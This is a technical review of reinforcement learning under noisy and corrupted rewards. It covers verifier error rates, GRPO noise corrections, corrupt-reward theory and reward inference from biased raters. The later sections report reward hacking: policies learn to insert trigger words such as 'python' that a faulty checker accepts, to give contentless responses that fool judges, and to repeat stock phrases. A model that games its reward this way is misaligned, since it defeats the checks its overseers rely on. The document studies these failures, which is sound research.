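In mathematics and coding, training usually uses the verifier's verdict directly as a reward of 1 or 0, even when the verdict is wrong. If the errors are random, a designer who knows how often they occur can correct for them, but the correction has no effect if applied at the most obvious place in the training algorithm.

### What J does to an update

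The earlier formula for observed labels also gives the average reward of a response whose true reward r* is 1 or 0:

average observed reward = ρ0 + J × r*.

With a false-positive rate ρ0 of 0.1 and a false-negative rate ρ1 of 0.2, good responses earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1.

Policy-gradient training draws responses from the policy and changes its weights to make each response more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't make every response more likely at once. The ρ0 term therefore drops out, leaving an average update that is J times the one the true reward would produce. The policy learns to answer correctly but more slowly if J is positive, drifts at random if J is 0, and learns to answer wrongly if J is negative.

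Gupta and Joshi describe code-generation experiments by Rad that agree with all three predictions. However, J alone does not determine the policy's score. At J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

With a KL penalty, noisy rewards can permanently lower accuracy as well as slow learning, for the reason given earlier for shrunken preferences. If the penalty weight is β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) under the true reward, but only by exp(J/β) under the noisy one. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time and β is 0.5. The best policy solves it 65% of the time under the true reward and 50% under a noisy reward with J = 0.7, however long training lasts. Lowering β to 0.35 would restore the 65%.

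### Group-relative policy optimization

Many reasoning models learn through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often eight, and the verifier marks each one. GRPO then calculates an *advantage* for every response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO also clips each update, which limits how far the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) can move in one step. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

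If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Random errors can make the rewards differ when they should be equal. When all eight responses are correct and ρ1 is 0.2, the verifier rejects at least one of them 83% of the time. If it rejects exactly one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38. These errors cancel over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

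El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply the average update by J for Dr. GRPO and by J × σ/σ̃ for GRPO, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the GRPO factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 0.56 for one it solves 10% of the time and 0.36 for one it solves 95% of the time. Errors therefore slow GRPO most on very hard and very easy prompts.

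The same formula may explain part of Rad's result. J is 0.3 whether ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.6 or the reverse, but on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, the factor is 0.27 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

### The backward and forward corrections

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections for policy gradients. One, the backward correction, is the surrogate reward described earlier. At the example rates, it is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. It requires both error rates, and its variance grows as J shrinks.

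The forward correction leaves the reward alone and gives each response a weight, which multiplies its contribution to the update. An accepted response gets the weight ρ1 and a rejected one gets ρ1 − 1. The average weight of a truly good response is

(1 − ρ1) × ρ1 + ρ1 × (ρ1 − 1) = 0,

and that of a truly bad one is

ρ0 × ρ1 + (1 − ρ0) × (ρ1 − 1) = −J.

At the example rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which average 0 over good responses and −0.7 over bad ones. On average, the policy therefore learns only from bad responses, which it becomes less likely to produce. This necessarily makes good responses more likely, so the average update is again J times the correct one. Cai and colleagues present needing only ρ1 as an advantage of this method, since false positives are often harder to measure.

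The advantage is smaller than it looks because both weights equal the observed reward minus the constant 1 − ρ1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. Any other value of ρ1, or the uncorrected reward, would give the same average direction. Cai and colleagues concede this in an appendix but argue that the constant matters in practice, where batches are small and GRPO adds clipping and a KL penalty.

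### Why group normalization cancels the correction

Suppose the verifier gives eight responses the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 for the accepted responses and −0.58 for the rejected ones.

The backward correction turns the rewards into 1.286 and −0.143. Their mean is 0.214 and their standard deviation is 0.619, so normalizing them again gives 1.73 and −0.58. The forward weights, 0.2 and −0.8, have a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.433, and normalizing them gives the same two values. Subtracting the mean removes any constant a correction adds, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. Correcting the rewards before passing them to a standard GRPO program therefore has no effect on training.

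The correction must therefore replace part of the normalization. Cai and colleagues pass their corrected values directly to GRPO's clipped loss. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other seven responses and divide by a scale that doesn't depend on the current group. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing. El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction and keep the group mean, but they change the divisor. For Dr. GRPO it is 1. For GRPO they estimate the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had, by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that verifier errors add:

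Z = variance of corrected rewards − [m ρ1(1 − ρ1) + (1 − m) ρ0(1 − ρ0)] / J²,

where m is the group's mean corrected reward. The divisor is the square root of Z. For the group above, the methods give these values, with Cai and colleagues' scale set to 1:

| Method | Accepted response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Either correction, then group normalization | 1.73 | −0.58 |
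| Backward correction, Cai and colleagues | 1.22 | −0.41 |
| Forward correction, Cai and colleagues | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Corrected Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues | 1.07 | −0.36 |
| Corrected GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues | 2.27 | −0.76 |

In every row except the forward one, an accepted response counts three times as much as a rejected one. The backward correction changes only the size of the update. For Dr. GRPO, it divides every advantage by J, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and multiplying the KL penalty by J. A designer could get the same result by tuning those two settings directly, but the estimate of J is useful because it suggests how far to move them.

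The forward correction differs more from GRPO because each response's weight doesn't depend on the rest of the group. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.80, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

In small groups, El Mansouri and colleagues' method can produce a negative Z, the quantity whose square root it divides by. If the verifier accepts seven of eight responses at the example rates, Z is −0.09, because the group varies less than verifier errors alone would make it vary on average. The method then replaces Z with a small positive number, and dividing by its square root can greatly enlarge the advantages. Groups with a single rejection become common as the policy improves, and by then the rejection is often a mistake.

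### Re-checking a sample of rejected answers

Rule-based checkers make mostly false negatives, so Cai and colleagues estimate ρ1 during training. They send each rejected answer with a probability of 10% to a second checker, TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Dividing the number of overturned rejections by 0.1 estimates the number of false negatives in the whole batch, and

estimated ρ1 = false negatives / (false negatives + accepted answers).

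Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses and rejects 624. TinyV re-checks about 62 of the rejected responses, or 10%, and overturns 10, so the batch contains about 100 false negatives and ρ1 is 100/500, or 20%. Because 10 is a small count, chance alone could move the estimate between about 15% and 24%. Cai and colleagues therefore combine 90% of the previous estimate with 10% of the new one after each batch. The running estimate also follows ρ1 as the policy changes.

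The formula assumes that every answer the rule-based checker accepts is right and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV accepted 10% of wrong answers, the estimate in this example would rise from 20% to 28%. TinyV may have inflated the estimate in this way in the experiments. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV re-checked 9.3% of all responses and overturned 27% of the rejections it saw. If each rejection had a 10% chance of a second check, the rule-based checker was rejecting 93% of responses, and the formula gives a ρ1 of 78%. A value that high means that either the checker rejected most correct answers or TinyV accepted many wrong ones.

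A second checker can also correct rewards directly. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study that introduced TinyV used it whenever the rule-based checker rejected an answer. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per training step by 6%. Another combination of rules and a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both rates before training. They set aside 20% of the training problems, make half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them, and measure how often the reward model errs on each half. As long as the true J and the estimated J are both positive, a mistaken estimate changes only the size of the update, and the policy still moves in the right direction. But the reward model may detect altered numbers more easily than the policy's own mistakes, in which case the procedure underestimates ρ0.

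### Gains with artificial errors

El Mansouri and colleagues randomly flipped correct rewards at known rates and trained small language models with Dr. GRPO. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

| Policy and benchmark | ρ0, ρ1 | J | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
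| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The correction helped in every row but usually recovered less than half of the loss. This is to be expected because the correction restores the size of the average update but not the information that the errors destroyed.

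At the lower error rates in the table, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards than with true ones (71.0% against 65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Noisy rewards cannot carry more information than true ones, so it is also possible that the run without errors had a poor learning rate or KL weight, or scored low by chance.

Cai and colleagues report larger gains in a test where errors depended on the answer's format. The false-positive rate was 0.2 for all answers, while ρ1 was 0.05 for answers in standard form and 0.45 for others, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

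J is positive for both kinds of format in this test, so the theory predicts slower learning, not a score below the starting model's. Neither correction can remove the checker's bias toward standard formats, because each treats all accepted answers alike and all rejected answers alike. The gain may therefore come mostly from dropping group normalization, which had perhaps made uncorrected training unstable. A run without normalization or reward correction would show whether this explanation is right, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

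When trained with uncorrected random errors, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a science test unrelated to the training, which also looks like instability. With the corrections, its score stayed at about 74%.

When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the backward correction did well if the rates were too low and worse if they were too high. It divides by the estimated J, so overestimating the error rates lowers J and enlarges every update. The forward correction's results hardly changed.

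### Gains with real errors

The gains are much smaller when the errors are a verifier's own mistakes. Cai and colleagues trained four models on rewards from a rule-based checker, from a language-model judge, from the checker with TinyV overturning some of its rejections, and from the checker with both TinyV and the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | Judge | Rules and TinyV | With forward correction |
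|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker, compared with about 14 points in the test with format-dependent errors. When Cai and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, the correction raised two models' scores by 2.9 and 1.3 points and slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

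Overturning some rejections without applying the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four models. TinyV's false positives may be the cause, since each one rewards a wrong answer that the rules had correctly rejected.

The judge's poor results are consistent with other figures from the same paper. On 500 answers to MATH-500 problems, a language-model verifier wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. The 33.6% and 16.2% given earlier for this verifier are shares of all 500 answers, but J requires the share of incorrect answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected. The earlier J of 0.50 was therefore far too high. The verifier's J was at most 0.04, whatever share of the answers was correct, so a policy would learn almost nothing from its rewards.

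El Mansouri and colleagues replaced the verifier with existing reward models, converted their scores to 1 or 0, and corrected these rewards using error rates measured beforehand. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B with either of two reward models, and by 4.5 or 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the reward model. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of bad programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

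Their GRPO results suggest how much such numbers vary by chance. In one condition they corrected the rewards and then normalized as usual, which their own algebra shows is equivalent to no correction. With one reward model, this run scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run 76.5%. They read the drop as evidence that the correction needs the adjusted divisor, but two equivalent methods should not differ by 3.7 points unless training varies that much between runs. The full correction's gains in this test were smaller than that difference, at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

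### How many random errors a policy tolerates

Some policies learn well from very noisy rewards even without correction. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Without reversals it reached 75.85%. J is only 0.2 at 40%, so training time mattered more than reward accuracy. When the researchers reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the policy did not learn. The very low starting score suggests that part of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected form, which even a noisy reward may teach.

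In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed. J was 0.4 in that run, twice as high as in the run where Qwen2.5-7B did well, so J alone cannot predict how much noise a model will withstand.

The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are distributed within groups. In programming experiments by Plesner, reversing all rewards in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the run without errors, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that a group of eight correct answers still has eight equal rewards after all of them are reversed, so it produces no update. If each reward is instead flipped independently with 10% probability, such a group gets mixed rewards 57% of the time.

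El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected runs lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out three features of their training that make losses larger. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so a policy that learned more slowly had learned less by the end. A KL penalty lowered the highest accuracy the policy could reach, as in the example with β = 0.5. The main runs did not clip the updates, so a few misleading groups could change the policy a lot. In a short test, adding clipping raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points. The policies were also smaller than Lv's, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

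### The dispute over random rewards

A policy should learn nothing if J is zero, but one study that Gupta and Joshi review raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points by training it with random rewards. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

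The original study attributes the gain to clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token whose probability is 0.9 can rise to 1 in one step, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping can thus favour what the policy already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

Another study instead attributes the gains from random rewards to data contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen the problems before, and training with random rewards may only have helped it recall the answers. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

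A third group argues that whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model is to begin with. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal. They also found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen doesn't explain.

The three studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question remains open. Contamination best explains the failure on AIME 2025, but it may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a high MATH-500 score after noisy training does not by itself show that a Qwen model learned from the rewards. This somewhat weakens Lv's evidence for tolerance, although the failure to learn when 50% of rewards were reversed suggests that the rewards did matter in that study.

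### Wrong answers that the model itself prefers

Both corrections assume that the verifier's error rate depends only on whether a response is truly good, not on anything else about its content. Gupta and Joshi describe a test that breaks this assumption, in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they did this for 10% of the problems and by 9.8 points when they did it for all of them. The forward correction did not help even when they supplied the true error rates.

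For example, suppose the correct answer is 12, but the reference answer is 15, a mistake the model often makes. In a group of eight responses, four are 15, three are 12 and one is 9. The checker accepts the four 15s and rejects the rest. The forward correction gives each 15 a weight of ρ1 and each 12 a weight of ρ1 − 1, so for any ρ1 between 0 and 1 it makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. The backward correction would still reward 15 more than 12, because it preserves the order of the rewards whenever the estimated J is positive.

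Lv's reversals also affected whole questions, but they rewarded every wrong answer to a question equally, which spread the reward over many different mistakes. Here the reward all goes to one answer that the policy already produces often, and the error recurs with every new response. In Zhu and Kang's test, the only remedy that worked was rechecking the reference answers.

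## Systematic errors that more of the same data does not remove

Random errors average out over enough labels, but a checker with a wrong reference answer gives the same wrong verdict every time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies such errors in a general form and proves that a learner cannot detect them from ordinary reward data without further assumptions. It also proposes two remedies.

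### The corrupt-reward problem

Everitt and colleagues start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a policy moves between states by choosing actions. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged where the sensor works. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward of 1, whatever the true reward is.

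A policy's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the true rewards and corruption functions that the designer considers possible. The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers a designer who rules out nothing, so that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. For any policy,

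worst-case regret ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption functions change so that the sensor readings stay the same. Suppose the robot reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen:

| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0.8 |
| True reward if the shower reading is wrong | 0 | 0.8 |
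| True reward in the mirror image | 1 | 0.2 |

A robot that spends a share f of its time in the shower loses 0.8f per step in the first world and 0.8(1 − f) in the mirror image. Whatever f is, one of these losses is at least 0.4, which is half of what the robot would lose by always choosing the wrong room. More readings don't lower this minimum, because both worlds produce the same readings.

The theorem allows every sensor to be wrong, which is unrealistic, so Everitt and colleagues add assumptions. The designer has made some states safe from corruption, at most q of the other ("risky") states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the policy can reach any state and stay there. Even under these assumptions, a policy that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible with just two corrupt states. In such a case with ten risky states, its average regret is 0.9 per step.

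A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it prefers, but that state is corrupt in one of the worlds that fit its observations. Using a posterior protects the agent on average if the prior is right, but not in the worst case.

### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing contradicts the inflated reward reading in the shower. The first remedy is to collect reports about a state from other states as well. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

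Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the robot receives a report, not on which state the report concerns, and that at most q places are corrupt. The robot can then work out a state's true reward if it receives reports about that state in at least one place known to be safe, or in more than 2q places (three are enough if one place is corrupt). In the second case, the robot takes a majority vote, since at most q reports are false and at least q + 1 are true. If every state meets one of the two conditions, a robot that explores will learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret can fall to zero.

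For systematic errors, the number of separate sources matters, not the number of reports they give. A thousand labels from one biased judge may count as one source. An ensemble may also count as one source if its members learned the same error from shared data.

Everitt and colleagues think that occasional careful evaluations by a person could meet the first condition, if the robot receives them in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Watching a person act is less reliable, because actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. The proof covers only faults in how reports reach the robot, so it does not apply when a person is wrong about the shower and gives the same wrong answer in the kitchen and in the laboratory.

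### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy, *quantilisation*, needs no new data. Everitt and colleagues take it from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. A policy that maximises observed reward sends the agent to the shower, whereas quantilisation picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ.

Suppose there are N states, of which q are corrupt, and at least (1 − δ)N have an observed reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all q corrupt states pass the threshold and have a true reward of 0, while the others that pass have a true reward of exactly δ. The average true reward is then at least

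δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), which keeps the regret per step at or below 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². This limit is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. The method therefore works when good options are plentiful and corrupt ones are rare. As in the simple case above, the proof requires that the policy can stay in the state it picks. Everitt and colleagues give a version without this requirement, but its guarantee is often weak and it takes too much computation to use.

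Quantilisation was tested on a small grid where one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles truly worth 0.9 each, standard Q-learning earned an observed reward of 0.92 per step and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 earned a true reward of 0.77. With only one goal tile, it earned 0.05. Choosing equally often between that tile and the corrupt one would average 0.45, so the implementation probably missed the goal tile in most runs. A threshold of 0.2 came closer to that average, at 0.38.

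Corrupt options may not be rare for a language model. If a judge accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, any wrong answer will score highly once the phrase is added. Drawing the candidates from the starting policy would help if that policy seldom writes the phrase, but less so as training made the phrase more common.

### A wrong model of the rater

People can also introduce a fixed error. *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) explicitly states the usual assumption that a demonstrator misjudges the reward of each action by a random amount, drawn afresh at every choice and independent of the situation. With a suitable noise distribution, this leads to the Boltzmann formula, in which the demonstrator is exponentially more likely to choose better actions.

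If raters err systematically rather than at random, more labels make the reward estimate more precise but leave it wrong. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5 units of reward, but raters overrate the long answer by 1 unit because it looks thorough. They then choose the long answer 62% of the time. With 100 labels, Bradley–Terry training estimates that the long answer is better by about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. With 10,000 labels, the estimate is still about 0.5, but the standard error falls to 0.02.

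Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much reward inference suffers from people's biases and from ignoring those biases. They simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task, then inferred rewards using either the correct model of the bias or the Boltzmann formula. Using the wrong model did much more damage than the biases themselves, and some biases made inference easier. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more steps away than they consider. Under the Boltzmann formula, this choice implies that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

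### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot correct for a person's biases by learning them together with the rewards unless we make further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which contains all of the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

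Suppose a student watches films on the night before every exam. The student may want to pass but procrastinate, may value films more than passing, or may want to fail and be acting effectively on that wish. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even a complete record of what the student would do in every situation does not determine the reward function.

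Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Every such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Once it does, a few more lines can specify that the student gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly that and always takes the highest immediate reward, so this empty explanation is among the shortest. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little length. A student who wants the opposite of everything, and plans as badly as possible to get it, behaves in the same way. The same ambiguity arose in the TriTrust method, where reversing every reward and every trust value fitted the labels equally well.

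These results hold for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would accept is longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The argument also applies to preference labels, because choosing between two responses is a form of behaviour. A designer who counts a vote for response A as evidence that A is better is making an assumption about how the rater chooses. Giving raters more time and asking them again provides useful evidence only if the designer assumes that slower answers are closer to what the raters value.

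People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a minimal set of them into the learning method. For example, one could start from the assumption that people are roughly rational and let the data adjust the planner from there. This makes reward learning possible, but observing more behaviour cannot show that the assumptions are right.

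### How accurate the model of the rater must be

No designer will have a perfect model of human error, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report one pessimistic and one optimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the mistake by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

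In the worst case, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behavior can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost as the model assumes but is slightly more likely to take exactly the recorded actions under a very different reward. Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit one dataset so precisely.

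The optimistic result rules out such people by requiring choice probabilities to change smoothly with the reward. As a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. Formally, the logarithm of each choice probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

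The number of observations does not appear in this bound, so if the model of the person is wrong, only a better model lowers it. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness condition fails.

Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the optimistic result. In grid navigation, they simulated people who underestimated chance or undervalued distant rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the real human. As they changed the assumed player step by step from a near-optimal one into this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the landing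 pad fell.

However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, and a bias can distort one number in fewer ways than it can distort a reward model with billions of weights. The experiments also moved the assumed model of the player directly toward the correct one, which a designer would not know. The bound does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection either, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model of the person would identify one true reward. Their results are a reason to improve models of human error, but they do not provide a way to confirm from behaviour alone that a model is correct.

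### False positives that a policy can learn to trigger

A fixed error does more harm when the policy can produce more of it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding chosen errors to an exact checker for arithmetic. The problems asked for sums and differences of several decimal numbers. They trained two language models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and then measured accuracy on new problems:

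| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
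| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The 85.6% and 0.6% come from separate training runs. The "python" run started at 20.6%, so training removed nearly all of the model's initial ability.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the model used them in different kinds of response. It put "Certainly" at the start of ordinary, mostly correct reasoning. With "python", it wrote computer code and then made up the output, because it could not run the code. Rewarding each word made the kind of response it appeared in more common. Once nearly every response contains a trigger, all responses to a problem get the same reward and the policy stops learning. Accuracy with "Certainly" therefore stayed at the level it had reached.

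Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how often the starting policy produced the trigger and on the trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, computed from the true rewards. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, a correct response has a true advantage of 1 and a wrong one has −1. If 20% of the responses with the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is −0.6.

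They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers with OLMo3-7B. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Accuracy collapsed when the trigger was frequent and its conditional advantage was negative. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer trigger with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because the model wrote the trigger less often as it learned to solve the problems. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. Each trigger phrase had only one training run, and all had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the boundary between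 these outcomes may differ for other models and tasks.

When the trigger, "python", earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that quantity depends only on true rewards, so a less reliable trigger does not change it. A more likely reason is that wrong answers with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, while correct answers earned 1. A policy that learns to solve most problems before the trigger spreads then gets more reward from solving them than from relying on the trigger.

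The checker's initial error rate, and therefore J, did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a checker that accepted near misses on both sides, yet it led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. Conversely, a checker that rejected every response in English began with a false-negative rate near 100% but only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that caused language-detection errors.

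Real verifiers also differ in whether policies learn to exploit their errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a weak language-model judge ended up giving the same stock phrase in 94% of its responses. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed after the policy found contentless responses that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on known weaknesses prevented these collapses, but a new search found inputs that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. By contrast, programming tests that passed some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8 points without changing accuracy on separate problems. The policy did not learn to produce more of these wrong programs over 800 steps.

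### How often a trusted check is needed

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was mostly only delayed. With "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker on every second step.

The policy usually kept using the trigger even when the checks worked. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which earned full reward from both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted every output and provided no learning signal, so the useful learning came from the steps with the exact checker.

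A trusted check resembles the safe place in Everitt and colleagues' first remedy, but alternating training uses it less effectively. Their robot can identify which reports to trust and uses them to override the others. In alternating training, a false reward changes the policy as much as a true one, and the exact checker's results are not used to correct the faulty checker's later verdicts. For a trigger like "python", the designer therefore has to run exact checks on half of the steps, and could probably drop the other half, which use the faulty checker, with little loss.
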